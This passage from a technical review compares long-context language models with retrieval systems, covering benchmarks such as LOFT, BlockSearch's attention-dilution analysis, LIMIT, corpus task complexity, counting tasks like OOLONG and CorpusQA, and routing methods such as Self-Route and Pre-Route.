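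Lee and colleagues compared how well Gemini answered questions when given the whole collection and when given only the 40 passages that Gecko ranked highest. The averages over six datasets were again almost equal, at 53% with the whole collection and 52% with the passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives both results for each dataset, in percent.

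| Dataset | Finding documents, Gemini | Finding documents, Gecko | Answering, whole collection | Answering, 40 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100 | 99 | 84 | 71 |
| TopiOCQA (questions in a conversation) | 49 | 36 | 34 | 35 |
| HotpotQA | 90 | 92 | 75 | 70 |
| MuSiQue | 42 | 29 | 55 | 45 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 61 | 57 | 44 | 55 |
| QUEST (questions that combine conditions) | 30 | 54 | 28 | 35 |

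Putting the whole collection in the window gave better results on the two multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Using the 40 passages gave better results on QAMPARI and QUEST, where an answer has to list several items. Lee and colleagues attribute the first result to Gemini's ability to reason across passages and the second to the retriever's ability to collect a complete set.

The 13-point gap on Natural Questions has a different cause. Gecko ranked the right passage first for 99% of the questions, so the 40 passages nearly always contained the evidence. The two prompts must have differed in some other way that helped the whole-collection runs, and that difference may also account for part of their lead on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Memorized answers explain less of these gaps. With no text at all, Gemini scored 37% on Natural Questions, 33% on HotpotQA and 10% on MuSiQue.

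### Weak spots and newer scores

Gemini's scores fell on both tasks at a million tokens. Its accuracy also dropped as the right passages moved towards the end of the collection. Putting the documents for the solved examples near the end reduced this effect, perhaps because the examples then drew the model's attention to that part of the collection.

LOFT is probably also easier than a test with retrieved distractors because it uses random passages, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. However, a larger collection will contain some hard distractors by chance.

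Weaker models had more trouble with the whole collection. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) reports document-finding scores for Llama 3.1 70B on 12 of the LOFT datasets at 128,000 tokens. With the whole collection in its context, Llama scored lower than a simple retrieval system on ten of them and tied on one. Retrieval led by only 86% to 84% on Natural Questions, but by 16% to 2% on QAMPARI. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) found that the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro with retrieved passages but much worse with the whole collection.

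Later models improved a good deal. Google's technical report on its 2025 models, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), gives scores on a part of LOFT that it calls hard retrieval:

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.9 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 69.8 |
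| Claude 4 Sonnet | 81.6 | – |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.0 | – |

These scores cover only part of the benchmark, so they can't be compared with the averages from 2024. The table also includes no score for a retriever, so it shows progress among models but not whether 69.8% would be enough to replace a search system. Developers of the leading 2026 models do not seem to have published LOFT scores.

### A small model reads 10,000 documents

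In July 2026, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues reported a harder test in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model only to name the right document and filled the collections with hard distractors. They built the model, BlockSearch, from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters and a context window of about 32,000 tokens.

BlockSearch gives each document a four-digit code and answers a question by writing the code of the best document. The tokens of a document attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, which keeps the computation manageable and lets many questions share one processed collection. The question comes last, and its tokens attend to everything before them. The model was trained on 256 documents at a time, with new random codes at every step. Earlier work had numbered the documents in order, as LOFT does. A model trained that way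 on small collections is never trained on the higher numbers, and in the tests its recall was near zero at 5,000 documents.

In ordinary training, the model always sees the correct earlier digits of a code, but in use it has to continue from its own first digit, which may be wrong. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore also trained the model on codes that it had started itself. At 5,000 documents, this raised recall at 1 (the share of questions for which the first choice is right) from 15.0% to 18.8% on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries with short passages.

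The tests used 400 questions from a dataset, each with its right passage and 24 hard distractors, for 10,000 documents in all. Smaller collections kept all 400 right passages and filled the remaining places at random from the other 9,600 documents. The main comparison was with a dense retriever (one that compares vectors) built from the same 0.6B model and trained on the same data. The table gives recall at 1 on MS MARCO, in percent.

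| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no special training | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

The smallest collection has about 45,000 tokens and the largest about 950,000. BlockSearch matches the retriever up to 1,000 documents, about four times the number it trained on. As the collection grows further, BlockSearch falls behind and eventually finds almost nothing. The same happens on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

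The dense retriever's score also fell by 75 points, although it compares each document with the question separately. The larger collections are harder because they contain more hard distractors as well as more text. A collection of 500 documents contains an average of only 0.25 of a question's 24 distractors, while a collection of 10,000 contains all 24. Some passages may also answer the question but be counted as wrong because they aren't labeled as answers, which would lower every score in the table.

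### Attention dilution

Gollapudi and colleagues traced the collapse to the way a model turns attention scores into weights. Each token in the collection gets a score $s$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Treating each document as a single token for simplicity, the weight of the right document $g$ is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{s_g}}{e^{s_g} + \sum_{j \neq g} e^{s_j}}$$

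Suppose the right document scores 8 and all the others score 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981 and $e^0$ is 1, the right document gets $2981/(2981+499) = 0.86$ of the weight among 500 documents and $2981/(2981+9999) = 0.23$ among 10,000. With 10,000 documents, it still has by far the highest score, but most of the weight goes to other documents, an effect called attention dilution.

Hard distractors make the right document's weight fall faster. A document that scores 6 adds 403 to the denominator, as much as 403 documents that score 0. If all 24 distractors score 6, the right document's weight among 10,000 documents falls from 0.23 to 0.13.

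The team measured the effect in the layer where BlockSearch determines the first digit of the code. With 500 documents, the right document's contribution was 91% as large as the layer's whole output, and with 10,000 it was 1%. The output itself shrank by only 36%, because contributions from the wrong documents replaced the right one's.

The number of documents accounts for only part of this. In the attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) that carry the search signal, the odds of attending to the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800. A collection 20 times as large would by itself reduce them by a factor of 20. The other factor of 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the other documents' scores. The documents' vectors hardly change as the collection grows, so the fall must come mainly from a change in the question's vector. Each layer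 computes that vector from the output of the layers before it, where dilution has probably mixed in text from wrong documents.

Some heads still gave the right document the highest score when the model as a whole missed it. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in this layer did so for 33% of the questions. At 10,000 the figure was only 8%, so most of the information was missing and combining the heads better could not have recovered it.

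### Two repairs

One repair multiplies all the attention scores by $c \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $c$ is a constant that the model learns for each layer. If the right document leads the rest by $\Delta$, its weight becomes approximately

$$\alpha_g \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - c\Delta}}$$

When $c\Delta$ is greater than 1, the right document's weight no longer shrinks as the collection grows. In the example with a lead of 8, setting $c$ to 0.16 leaves the scores unchanged at 500 documents and multiplies them by 1.48 at 10,000, which raises the weight at 10,000 from 0.23 to 0.93. With a lead of 5, $c\Delta$ is only 0.8, and the weight still falls from 0.23 at 500 documents to 0.14 at 10,000.

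The other fix is to drop most of the documents partway through the model. After the first 16 of its 28 layers, the model ranks all the documents by their attention scores and keeps the top 256 for the remaining layers. On the full MS MARCO collection, the right document was among these 256 for 96% of the questions. The later layers then process as many documents as they did in training, which may be one reason the method works.

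Gollapudi and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no strong match would pass on less information. The table gives recall at 1 on the largest collections. Its figures come from the paper's table, which differs from the paper's text by up to two points on some results.

| Method | Natural Questions (8,607 documents) | MS MARCO (10,000) | HotpotQA (10,000) |
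|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With a constant in the denominator | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| With scores scaled by log N | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| With the best 256 documents only | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| With scaling and selection | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

Either repair removes most of the collapse. Selecting documents does better than scaling on all three datasets, by about 2 points on MS MARCO, 4 on Natural Questions and 22 on HotpotQA. Using both adds little or nothing. At a million tokens, the repaired models come close to the dense retriever but do not clearly beat it on any dataset. A 0.3-point lead on MS MARCO is about one question in 400.

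The training reduced the model's general ability. BlockSearch scored 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 40.2% for the original Qwen model. Gollapudi and colleagues suggest that mixing in ordinary training text would avoid this, but they did not try it.

### LIMIT and the weakness of fixed vectors

The repaired model did beat the dense retriever on LIMIT, a benchmark from *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025). Each short document lists things a person likes, such as river otters, soy sauce or elm trees. A typical question is "Who likes Joshua Trees?", and each question has two correct documents.

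A retriever that gives each document one fixed vector can't return every possible combination of documents. For example, suppose the vectors have only one number each, and documents A, B and C have the values −1, 0 and 1. A positive question vector ranks them C, B, A, and a negative one ranks them A, B, C. No question can make A and C the top two. Vectors with more numbers allow more combinations, but the limit remains. Weller and colleagues proved that if vectors of length $d$ can return every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, then

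$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

where $2\gamma$ is the smallest gap in score between a right document and a wrong one. Questions that call for different sets need vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in $d$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, returning any 100 documents out of a million requires at least 425 numbers per vector, and returning any 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Many web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000.

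But this bound does not explain the poor scores on LIMIT. The questions use every pair among 46 documents, for which the formula requires only three numbers per vector. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, 12 numbers per vector were enough. Yet none of the trained retrievers, whose vectors have 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, solved even the version with only those 46 documents. Training on similar questions barely helped. A trained encoder has to fit dozens of unrelated likes into one vector, and it seems to lose the individual items.

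A model that attends to the text can match the question against each item separately. Gollapudi and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model's first choice was either of the two right documents. With 46 documents, BlockSearch with both repairs scored 50.1% and the dense retriever scored 17.6%. With 10,000 documents (about 1.7 million tokens), the scores fell to 13.5% and 2.9%. Without the repairs, BlockSearch scored 0.1%.

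The dense retriever is a weak baseline on this test, however. BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score on the full set of 50,000 documents. But its score fell by nearly 90% on the 46-document version when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms. Still, for a developer who needed to search lists like these, adding BM25 to an ordinary retriever would cost much less than running a model over a million tokens.

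BlockSearch also did poorly on a second unfamiliar benchmark, OBLIQ, where the link between question and document is indirect, as when two maths problems share a technique. All its versions had recall at 1 below 1% on the three tasks tested, and the dense retriever was slightly ahead on two of them.

### What carries over to frontier models

Qwen3-0.6B is very small by 2026 standards, and Gollapudi and colleagues tested it on collections up to 40 times as large as those it trained on. Google built Gemini 3 Flash for long inputs, and its scores did not collapse. Hard distractors probably caused most of its fall from 95.0% to 16.2%, because at every collection size it scored within four points of the dense retriever, which computes no attention over the collection. Dilution may have lowered its score by a few points at most, but nobody outside Google can measure Gemini's attention weights to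 check. Gollapudi and colleagues instead present the fall as the same degradation they saw in BlockSearch.

Tests with easy distractors would not have shown even this drop. When Banerjee and colleagues planted single facts in long stretches of unrelated text, Gemini 3 Flash answered every question about them at lengths of 10,000 to 100,000, though there were only about 16 questions at each length.

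On this evidence, a general-purpose model of 2026 can, without special training, search a million tokens about as well as a small dedicated retriever. That is a fairly low bar, because stronger retrievers exist, including the 8-billion-parameter one that chose the hard distractors for this test. The study did not include the strongest language models of late 2026, which may well do better than Gemini 3 Flash.

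Recall at 1 is also a stricter measure than most systems need. A retriever that passes 100 or more documents to a reader only has to include the right one, and BlockSearch's selection step did that for 96% of the MS MARCO questions with 256 documents.

### Selective attention as retrieval

Selecting 256 documents out of 10,000 is a form of retrieval, and BlockSearch is closer to a retrieve-then-read pipeline than Gollapudi and colleagues suggest. They distinguish the two because BlockSearch ranks documents by the model's own attention scores and needs no separate encoder, index or fixed document vectors. But its tokens attend only within their own document, so the model computes each document's vectors before it sees any question. Like DPR, it stores these vectors, compares them with the question by dot products and keeps the highest-scoring documents. In their 2023 comparison, Xu and colleagues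 had already described a retriever as attention that gives zero weight to everything it skips.

DPR stores one vector per passage, while BlockSearch stores many vectors per token, which lets it match a single item in a long list. Its selection step can also be trained together with the rest of the model. But BlockSearch needs 112 kilobytes of memory per token, or about 101 gigabytes for the 10,000 MS MARCO documents, which the team spread over eight GPUs. A vector index of the same documents takes about 20 megabytes.

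These requirements put collections of billions of tokens out of reach. The 2018 Wikipedia, at about three billion tokens, would need roughly 340 terabytes of memory even for this very small model, compared with about 43 gigabytes for an index with one vector per passage. Search time is also a problem. BlockSearch took 4.5 seconds per question with 10,000 documents. Selection reduced this to 0.84 seconds, but the first 16 layers still compare the question with every token, while vector search software can skip most of a collection.

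A retriever could still narrow such a collection to the 10,000 or so short passages that fit in a million-token window and leave the final choice to the model. It could then be much less precise than a retriever that returns five passages, as long as the model could pick the right passage out of thousands of similar ones.

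## Which questions a few passages cannot answer

A retriever that narrows billions of tokens to a few thousand passages is useful only if those passages contain the answer. They usually do when a question asks for one fact. But some questions concern the collection as a whole, such as a request for every contradiction in a set of medical papers. No single claim resembles an answer to that request, because a contradiction involves at least two claims.

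### Corpus task complexity

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify questions by their corpus task complexity, which is how fast the number of small checks needed to answer them grows with the number of documents, $N$. They imagine an oracle, such as a language model, that makes these checks one at a time. It can judge, for example, whether a document answers a question or whether two claims conflict.

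A task $T$ is a set of samples $(C_i, q_i, a_i)$, each with a collection, a question and an answer. Let $A_T$ be the procedure that solves all the samples with the fewest checks, and $f_{A_T}(C_i, q_i)$ the number of checks it makes on one of them. The task belongs to the class $O_T(g(N))$ if some constant $\alpha$ satisfies

$$f_{A_T}(C_i, q_i) \le \alpha\, g(N) \quad \text{for all } (C_i, q_i, a_i) \in T$$

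To find out when the company Ralph Lauren was founded, the oracle checks each document once, which takes 100 checks for 100 documents. To find every contradiction among 100 claims, it has to check all $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs. With only three documents or claims, both tasks take three checks. The number of checks grows linearly in the first task, with $g(N) = N$, and quadratically in the second, with $g(N) = N^2$.

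Two-step factual questions are also linear. For the question about the actress who first voiced Meg on *Family Guy*, the oracle goes through the collection once for her name and again for her birthplace. That takes $2N$ checks, so $\alpha$ is 2 and $g(N)$ is still $N$. The question determines the number of steps, so that number does not grow with the collection. On the 21 million passages of the 2018 Wikipedia, this question would take 42 million checks, and finding all contradictions about 220 trillion.

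Singhal and colleagues classified 12 commonly used tasks, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and all were linear. Since it is hard to prove that a procedure makes the fewest possible checks, they relied on the best procedure they could think of. A task's class also depends on which checks the oracle can make. One of their quadratic tasks asks which passages appear in only one of two shuffled collections. The matching passages are exact copies, so an ordinary program with a lookup table could find the unmatched ones in a single pass.

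### Twenty-two tasks on up to 32,000 tokens

Singhal and colleagues added ten harder tasks, most with quadratic or nearly quadratic complexity. These include finding contradictions, matching questions to the documents that answer them, sorting abstracts into topics and restoring the order of shuffled sentences. The team then trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately on each of the 22 tasks. Most tasks had 20,000 training examples, spread evenly over five lengths from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the tests used the same five lengths.

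Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.910 at 2,000 tokens to 0.788 at 32,000 on the linear tasks, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the harder tasks. In the contradiction task, the number of claims rose about 14-fold, from 56 to 762, while the number of pairs of claims rose about 188-fold, from 1,540 to about 290,000.

The gap was wider on texts longer than any in training. On ten of the tasks, tested at 128,000 tokens, the model kept 28% to 100% of its 32,000-token score on the linear tasks but only 4% to 14% on the harder ones.

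Qwen3.5-4B is a small model, and a leading model would probably do much better at 32,000 tokens. Several of the tasks are also artificial. In the contradiction task, a language model wrote one claim of each pair, and Singhal and colleagues suspect this makes the pairs easier to spot than real contradictions.

### Reading each document separately

Full attention takes a lot of computation for a large collection. Singhal and colleagues also tested the less demanding design that BlockSearch uses, in which only the question and answer tokens attend across documents. This restriction made almost no difference on any of the 12 linear tasks, but it lowered the average score on the harder tasks by 27% at 2,000 tokens and by 66% at 32,000.

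The likely reason is that a factual question needs no comparison between documents. The model can match the question's tokens against each document separately, because nothing in one document changes whether another contains the answer. A contradiction, however, exists only between two claims. If the model processes each document separately, it computes the same vectors for "smoking protects against this cancer" whether or not another document reports the opposite, so the few tokens at the end have to find the conflict among all the pairs of claims. With full attention, the later claim can attend to the earlier one, so the model can register the conflict as it reads.

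Even in the restricted version, some information could pass between documents. Singhal and colleagues restricted only Qwen3.5's attention layers, and the other three quarters of its layers keep a running summary of the text so far. This summary evidently did not make up for the missing comparisons. Models from the Llama and OLMo families showed the same contrast on HotpotQA and the contradiction task.

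These experiments compared attention designs, so any conclusion about top-k retrieval is an inference. A retriever like DPR also encodes each document separately. It compares the question with each document, which suits factual questions, but it never compares two documents with each other. To find contradictions, a developer could use each claim as a search query. For 100 claims with five results each, the language model would check at most 500 pairs instead of 4,950, but it would miss any contradiction that the retriever ranked below the top five.

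The linear tasks are not all alike, however. The restricted model matched full attention only after a training schedule that began mostly with full attention and gradually moved to restricted attention. Without the schedule, its average score was almost the same on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but 0.581 lower on OOLONG, which asks for counts and other totals, and 0.773 lower on a task of finding the reviews with the least common rating or product category. Like a factual question, the last two tasks need one check per document, but their answers depend on the results of all the checks.

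### Evidence in one place, in linked places and throughout the text

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) distinguishes a task's scope, the amount of information it needs, from its dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find in the text. It concludes that few benchmarks are demanding in both respects. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned the two ideas into measurements. If a text has $L$ tokens, of which $S$ are evidence, and the stretch from the first piece of evidence to the last has $H$ tokens, then

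$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 100 tokens each, and the span from the start of the first to the end of the second is 50,000 tokens. The scope is $200/100{,}000 = 0.002$ and the dispersion is $49{,}800/99{,}800$, or about 0.5.

These measurements help separate three cases that people often confuse:

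| Where the evidence is | Example | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | When was the company founded? | near 0 | 0 |
| A few linked places | Where was the actress who first voiced Meg born? | near 0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Throughout the text | How many of these reviews are negative? | close to 1 | high |

Dispersion alone can't distinguish the last two cases, because two sentences at opposite ends of a book also have a dispersion near 1. The difference matters for retrieval because the top five chunks can include both sentences but not a thousand reviews.

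Qin and colleagues tested four models on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with the whole text in the prompt. Longer texts lowered scores sharply when the evidence was dispersed, but had little effect when it was in one area. At a given length, greater scope and dispersion also went with modestly lower scores. Scores were about 2.1 points lower at the 75th percentile of scope than at the 25th, and about 1.1 points lower for the same difference in dispersion.

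The questions came from benchmarks that require reasoning over long texts, but the evidence for the median question made up only 0.66% of its text. That is about 700 tokens in a text of the median length, 103,000 tokens. An ideal retriever could therefore supply everything needed for many of these questions in a very short prompt.

### Repeated searching and linked evidence

The DeepMind researchers identified four causes of failed retrieval, including questions that take several steps to answer. Searching again after reading the first results can fix this, but it does not help when the evidence is spread throughout the text.

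Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared the two cases using Qwen2.5-7B. Their dataset, GlobalQA, has questions about more than 2,000 résumés that require counting, sorting or finding extremes. IRCoT is a method that alternates between reasoning and searching. The scores are F1:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | GlobalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
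| One search | 12.75 | 16.58 | 4.53 | 1.51 |
| IRCoT | 33.50 | 41.10 | 8.90 | 1.02 |

Repeated searching at least roughly doubled the scores on the three multi-hop datasets but did not improve them on GlobalQA. Each search returned 20 documents, and 42.6% of the GlobalQA questions need more than 20, so a single search could not have found all the evidence for those questions. The retrieved documents also overlapped little with the right ones.

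Missing documents probably don't fully explain scores this low. Luo and colleagues' system, which filters whole documents and passes them to counting and sorting tools, scored only 2.93 with the same model and 6.63 with one twice the size. The reference answers depend on an automatic judgement of which résumés match a question, and a count that is off by one scores zero.

### Counting

Counting challenges the idea that linear tasks suit retrieval. To count the spam messages in a list, an oracle checks each message once and a program adds up the results. A top-$k$ retriever also makes one comparison per message, but it keeps only $k$ of the results. Discarding the rest does no harm when one document holds the answer, but a count needs every result.

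Retrieval is also much more likely to miss a needed passage for a counting question than for a multi-hop question, because counting usually requires more passages. If a retriever finds each needed passage 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all of twenty passages only 36% of the time. Increasing $k$ helps, but the developer has to choose $k$ without knowing how many passages match, which is the number the user wants to find out.

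*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a system that gave the wrong count when asked "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" because its retriever ranked one of the relevant chunks too low. Letting the system search longer did not help, because it stopped once it had found some of the evidence. The paper's own method first filters the collection by words such as "legal" and "law", then loosens or tightens the filter.

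Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built OOLONG to test this kind of question. Its synthetic half consists of long lists of short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model has to classify the items itself and then answer questions such as which category is the most common in April. A numerical answer that is off by $d$ scores $0.75^d$, so an answer of 17 earns 0.42 if the right count is 20. These are average scores in percent, with the whole list in the prompt:

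| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 81.94 | 62.42 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 76.12 | 46.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 55.67 | 48.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.13 | 56.83 | 25.06 |

Models can fail to answer correctly even with all the evidence in the window. Supplying the correct categories raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classifying the items is not the main difficulty. Some of the decline in scores comes from unanswered questions. On 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-5, largely because it declined to try most questions at that length.

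Retrieval did even worse than reading the whole text. The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, with questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search the transcripts with BM25 and run code, in up to five steps. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole text when there was one transcript (about 55,000 tokens), and 18 points lower when there were two. These questions may need dozens of separate details, so a search with more steps might close part of the gap.

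A coding agent can do better than a model that reads the whole list in one go. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 on 199 of the synthetic questions, with lists of up to four million tokens. The agent, which had no retriever, scored 71.75%, and the full-text method scored 59.22%.

### Totals across reports, and things that are missing

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, found a similar pattern in more realistic documents. They extracted figures from financial, educational and property reports into a data table, computed answers from it, and gave the models only the reports. One question asks for the companies whose basic earnings per share exceed their diluted earnings per share. The results table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in percent. For the middle column, the model read the collection piece by piece and answered from fixed-size notes.

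| Collection | Whole text | Notes | Retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | 80.19 | 67.58 | 55.85 |
| 1M | 50.73 | 44.95 | 17.38 |
| 4M | – | 22.14 | 2.43 |
| 10M | – | 11.13 | 1.20 |

Each report has at least 10,240 tokens, so the smallest collections average at most about nine reports, and retrieval still works for over half the questions. At one million tokens, reading the whole text scores almost three times as high as retrieval. The two largest collections do not fit in the context window, and in some runs on them the retriever returned fewer chunks than there were reports, which made a correct answer impossible. Taking notes on everything worked better than retrieval at every size, but at ten million tokens it failed on almost nine questions in ten.

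Questions about what a text leaves out are even harder to answer by retrieval, because there is no passage to find. If none of the top five chunks of a contract mentions early termination, the contract may have no such clause, or the retriever may have missed it. Finding out which requires checking the whole contract.

### Training a model to reason over the full text

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, trained small Qwen3 models to quote from a long text while reasoning about it. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and useful quotations. The reward for a quotation $s$, given the question $x$ and the text $c$, is

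$$r(s, x, c) = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable the quotation is under a separate, frozen model, averaged over its tokens. A passage gets a high reward if it is hard to guess without the text but easy to guess with it. In one example, a sentence with a random identifier got a reward of 0.91, and a commonplace remark got 0.38.

Yu and colleagues compared the result with retrieval on LongBench v2. R-Search and AutoRefine are models trained to search repeatedly.

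| System | Text it reads | All questions | Over 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Search, 7 billion parameters | repeated searches | 28.43 | 28.70 |
| AutoRefine, 7 billion (better version) | repeated searches | 28.43 | 29.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | whole text | 32.99 | 34.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | one search | 34.59 | 39.81 |
| LongR, from Qwen3-8B | whole text | 36.23 | 39.12 |

LongR scored highest overall, but it beat the single search by only 1.64 points, or about eight of the 503 questions. Repeating the LongR test with other random seeds gave scores from 35.79 to 37.77, so a lead of this size is uncertain. On the longest texts, the single search was slightly ahead, perhaps because LongR had trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens. LongR beat the repeated searches by nearly eight points, but those systems use different base models, and their scores are close to what guessing would give.

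The test conditions also matter more than the training. In *Route Before Retrieve*, an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored higher with the whole text than LongR did here. The quotation reward seems useful, since a model trained with the same prompts but without that reward scored 31.81. But Yu and colleagues did not give the same training to a model that answers from retrieved passages, and such a model might have gained as much.

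## Choosing per question, searching in steps, and what each costs

A question about a contract may need a single clause or the whole document, so a system can start from a few retrieved passages and read more only when they are not enough. The hard part is knowing whether they are enough, which most of these methods leave to the language model.

### Self-Route

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, a DeepMind paper, found that models often give the same answer from five retrieved chunks as from the whole text. Its method, Self-Route, tries the chunks first. The model gets the question and the chunks, with an instruction to write "unanswerable" if the chunks do not contain the answer. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system asks again with the whole text in the prompt. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer.

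If the chunks have $R$ tokens, the document has $D$ tokens and the model answers a share $a$ of the questions from the chunks, the expected input per question is

$$R + (1-a)D$$

Every question uses the $R$ retrieved tokens, and each question that the model declines to answer from them uses another $D$. With 1,500 retrieved tokens, a document of 100,000 tokens and $a = 0.77$, this comes to an average of $1{,}500 + 0.23 \times 100{,}000 = 24{,}500$ tokens per question, about a quarter of the document. Self-Route uses fewer tokens than always reading the whole text if $a$ is greater than $R/D$. Here $R/D$ is 1.5%, but for a text of 3,000 tokens the model would have to answer more than half the questions from the chunks.

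The table shows what happened on the team's nine datasets.

| Model | Answered from the chunks | Tokens used, relative to the whole text | Score with Self-Route | Change from the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 38% | 46.41 | −3.29 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 61% | 48.89 | +0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 39% | 35.32 | +3.25 |

Gemini used 38% of the tokens, more than the 24.5% in the example, because most of the texts are much shorter than 100,000 tokens. On the seven shorter datasets, the five chunks alone make up 17% of the whole text.

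GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain from Self-Route is partly an artefact. On MuSiQue it scored 34.44 with Self-Route, about twice its score with either the chunks or the whole text. Most of that gain came from the 50 questions it could answer with no text at all, where its average works out at about 78 with Self-Route and 33 with the whole text. Self-Route's prompts probably left the model freer to answer from memory.

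Retrieving more chunks lets the model answer more questions in the first step, but it also adds tokens to every question. On the seven shorter datasets, Self-Route with Gemini used the fewest tokens when it retrieved five chunks. Its token use rose to 54% of that needed to read the whole text with ten chunks, and to 103% with 50, which is more than reading everything.

### When the model misjudges its evidence

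If the model declines to answer from the chunks even though they contain the answer, the system wastes tokens on reading the whole text but will probably still get the answer right. If the model accepts a wrong answer from the chunks, the system never reads the whole text, where it would have found the correct one.

Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have made the second mistake more often than GPT-4o. On the two sets of questions about novels, it answered 56% and 62% from the chunks and scored 5.6 and 8.7 points lower than with the whole text. GPT-4o answered 27% and 47% from the chunks and scored slightly higher than with the long text. GPT-4o's window can't hold an average novel, so the chunks may have included passages that didn't fit in it.

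In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen and colleagues checked Self-Route's decisions by answering the LaRA questions both from retrieved chunks and from the whole text. They counted the whole text as the right choice only where it gave a better answer. Across 12 model settings, Self-Route made the right choice for 42% to 57% of the questions, while always using the chunks would have been right for 60% to 82%. This standard is strict because it counts reading the whole text as a mistake when both methods do equally well, even though its only drawback is the extra tokens.

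Self-Route did worst on LaRA's hallucination detection questions, where its choices were right only 22% of the time. The text does not answer these questions, so a model that writes "unanswerable" after reading the chunks has in effect answered correctly, but Self-Route treats that reply as a signal to read the whole document.

### Choosing before retrieval

Chen and colleagues' method, Pre-Route, chooses between retrieved chunks and the whole text before any search. A language model acting as the router gets the question, the document's title, type, length and opening lines, and a description of the retriever and the answering model. It then follows six steps of written guidelines to make the choice, considering factors including how widely the evidence is likely to be spread and whether the document fits in the context window.

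The researchers used large models as routers. They also trained a small router, Qwen3-1.7B, on the large models' written reasoning, keeping only the examples that ended in the right choice. The table compares this small router with Self-Route on LaRA, where answers are graded from 0 to 4.

| Answering model | Always chunks | Always whole text | Self-Route | Pre-Route | Questions sent to the whole text, Self-Route | Same, Pre-Route |
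|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 | 2.98 | 3.04 | 3.16 | 28% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 3.33 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.43 | 34% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.38 | 3.44 | 3.36 | 3.51 | 31% | 21% |

On LaRA, Pre-Route scored higher than Self-Route and read the whole text less often, but with the strongest Qwen model it still scored lower than always reading the whole text. The small router was trained on other LaRA questions, so LongBench v2 is the fairer test. With Qwen3-235B as both router and reasoning reader, Pre-Route and Self-Route both scored 50% on LongBench v2, and Pre-Route used the whole text for 38% of the questions, compared with 47% for Self-Route.

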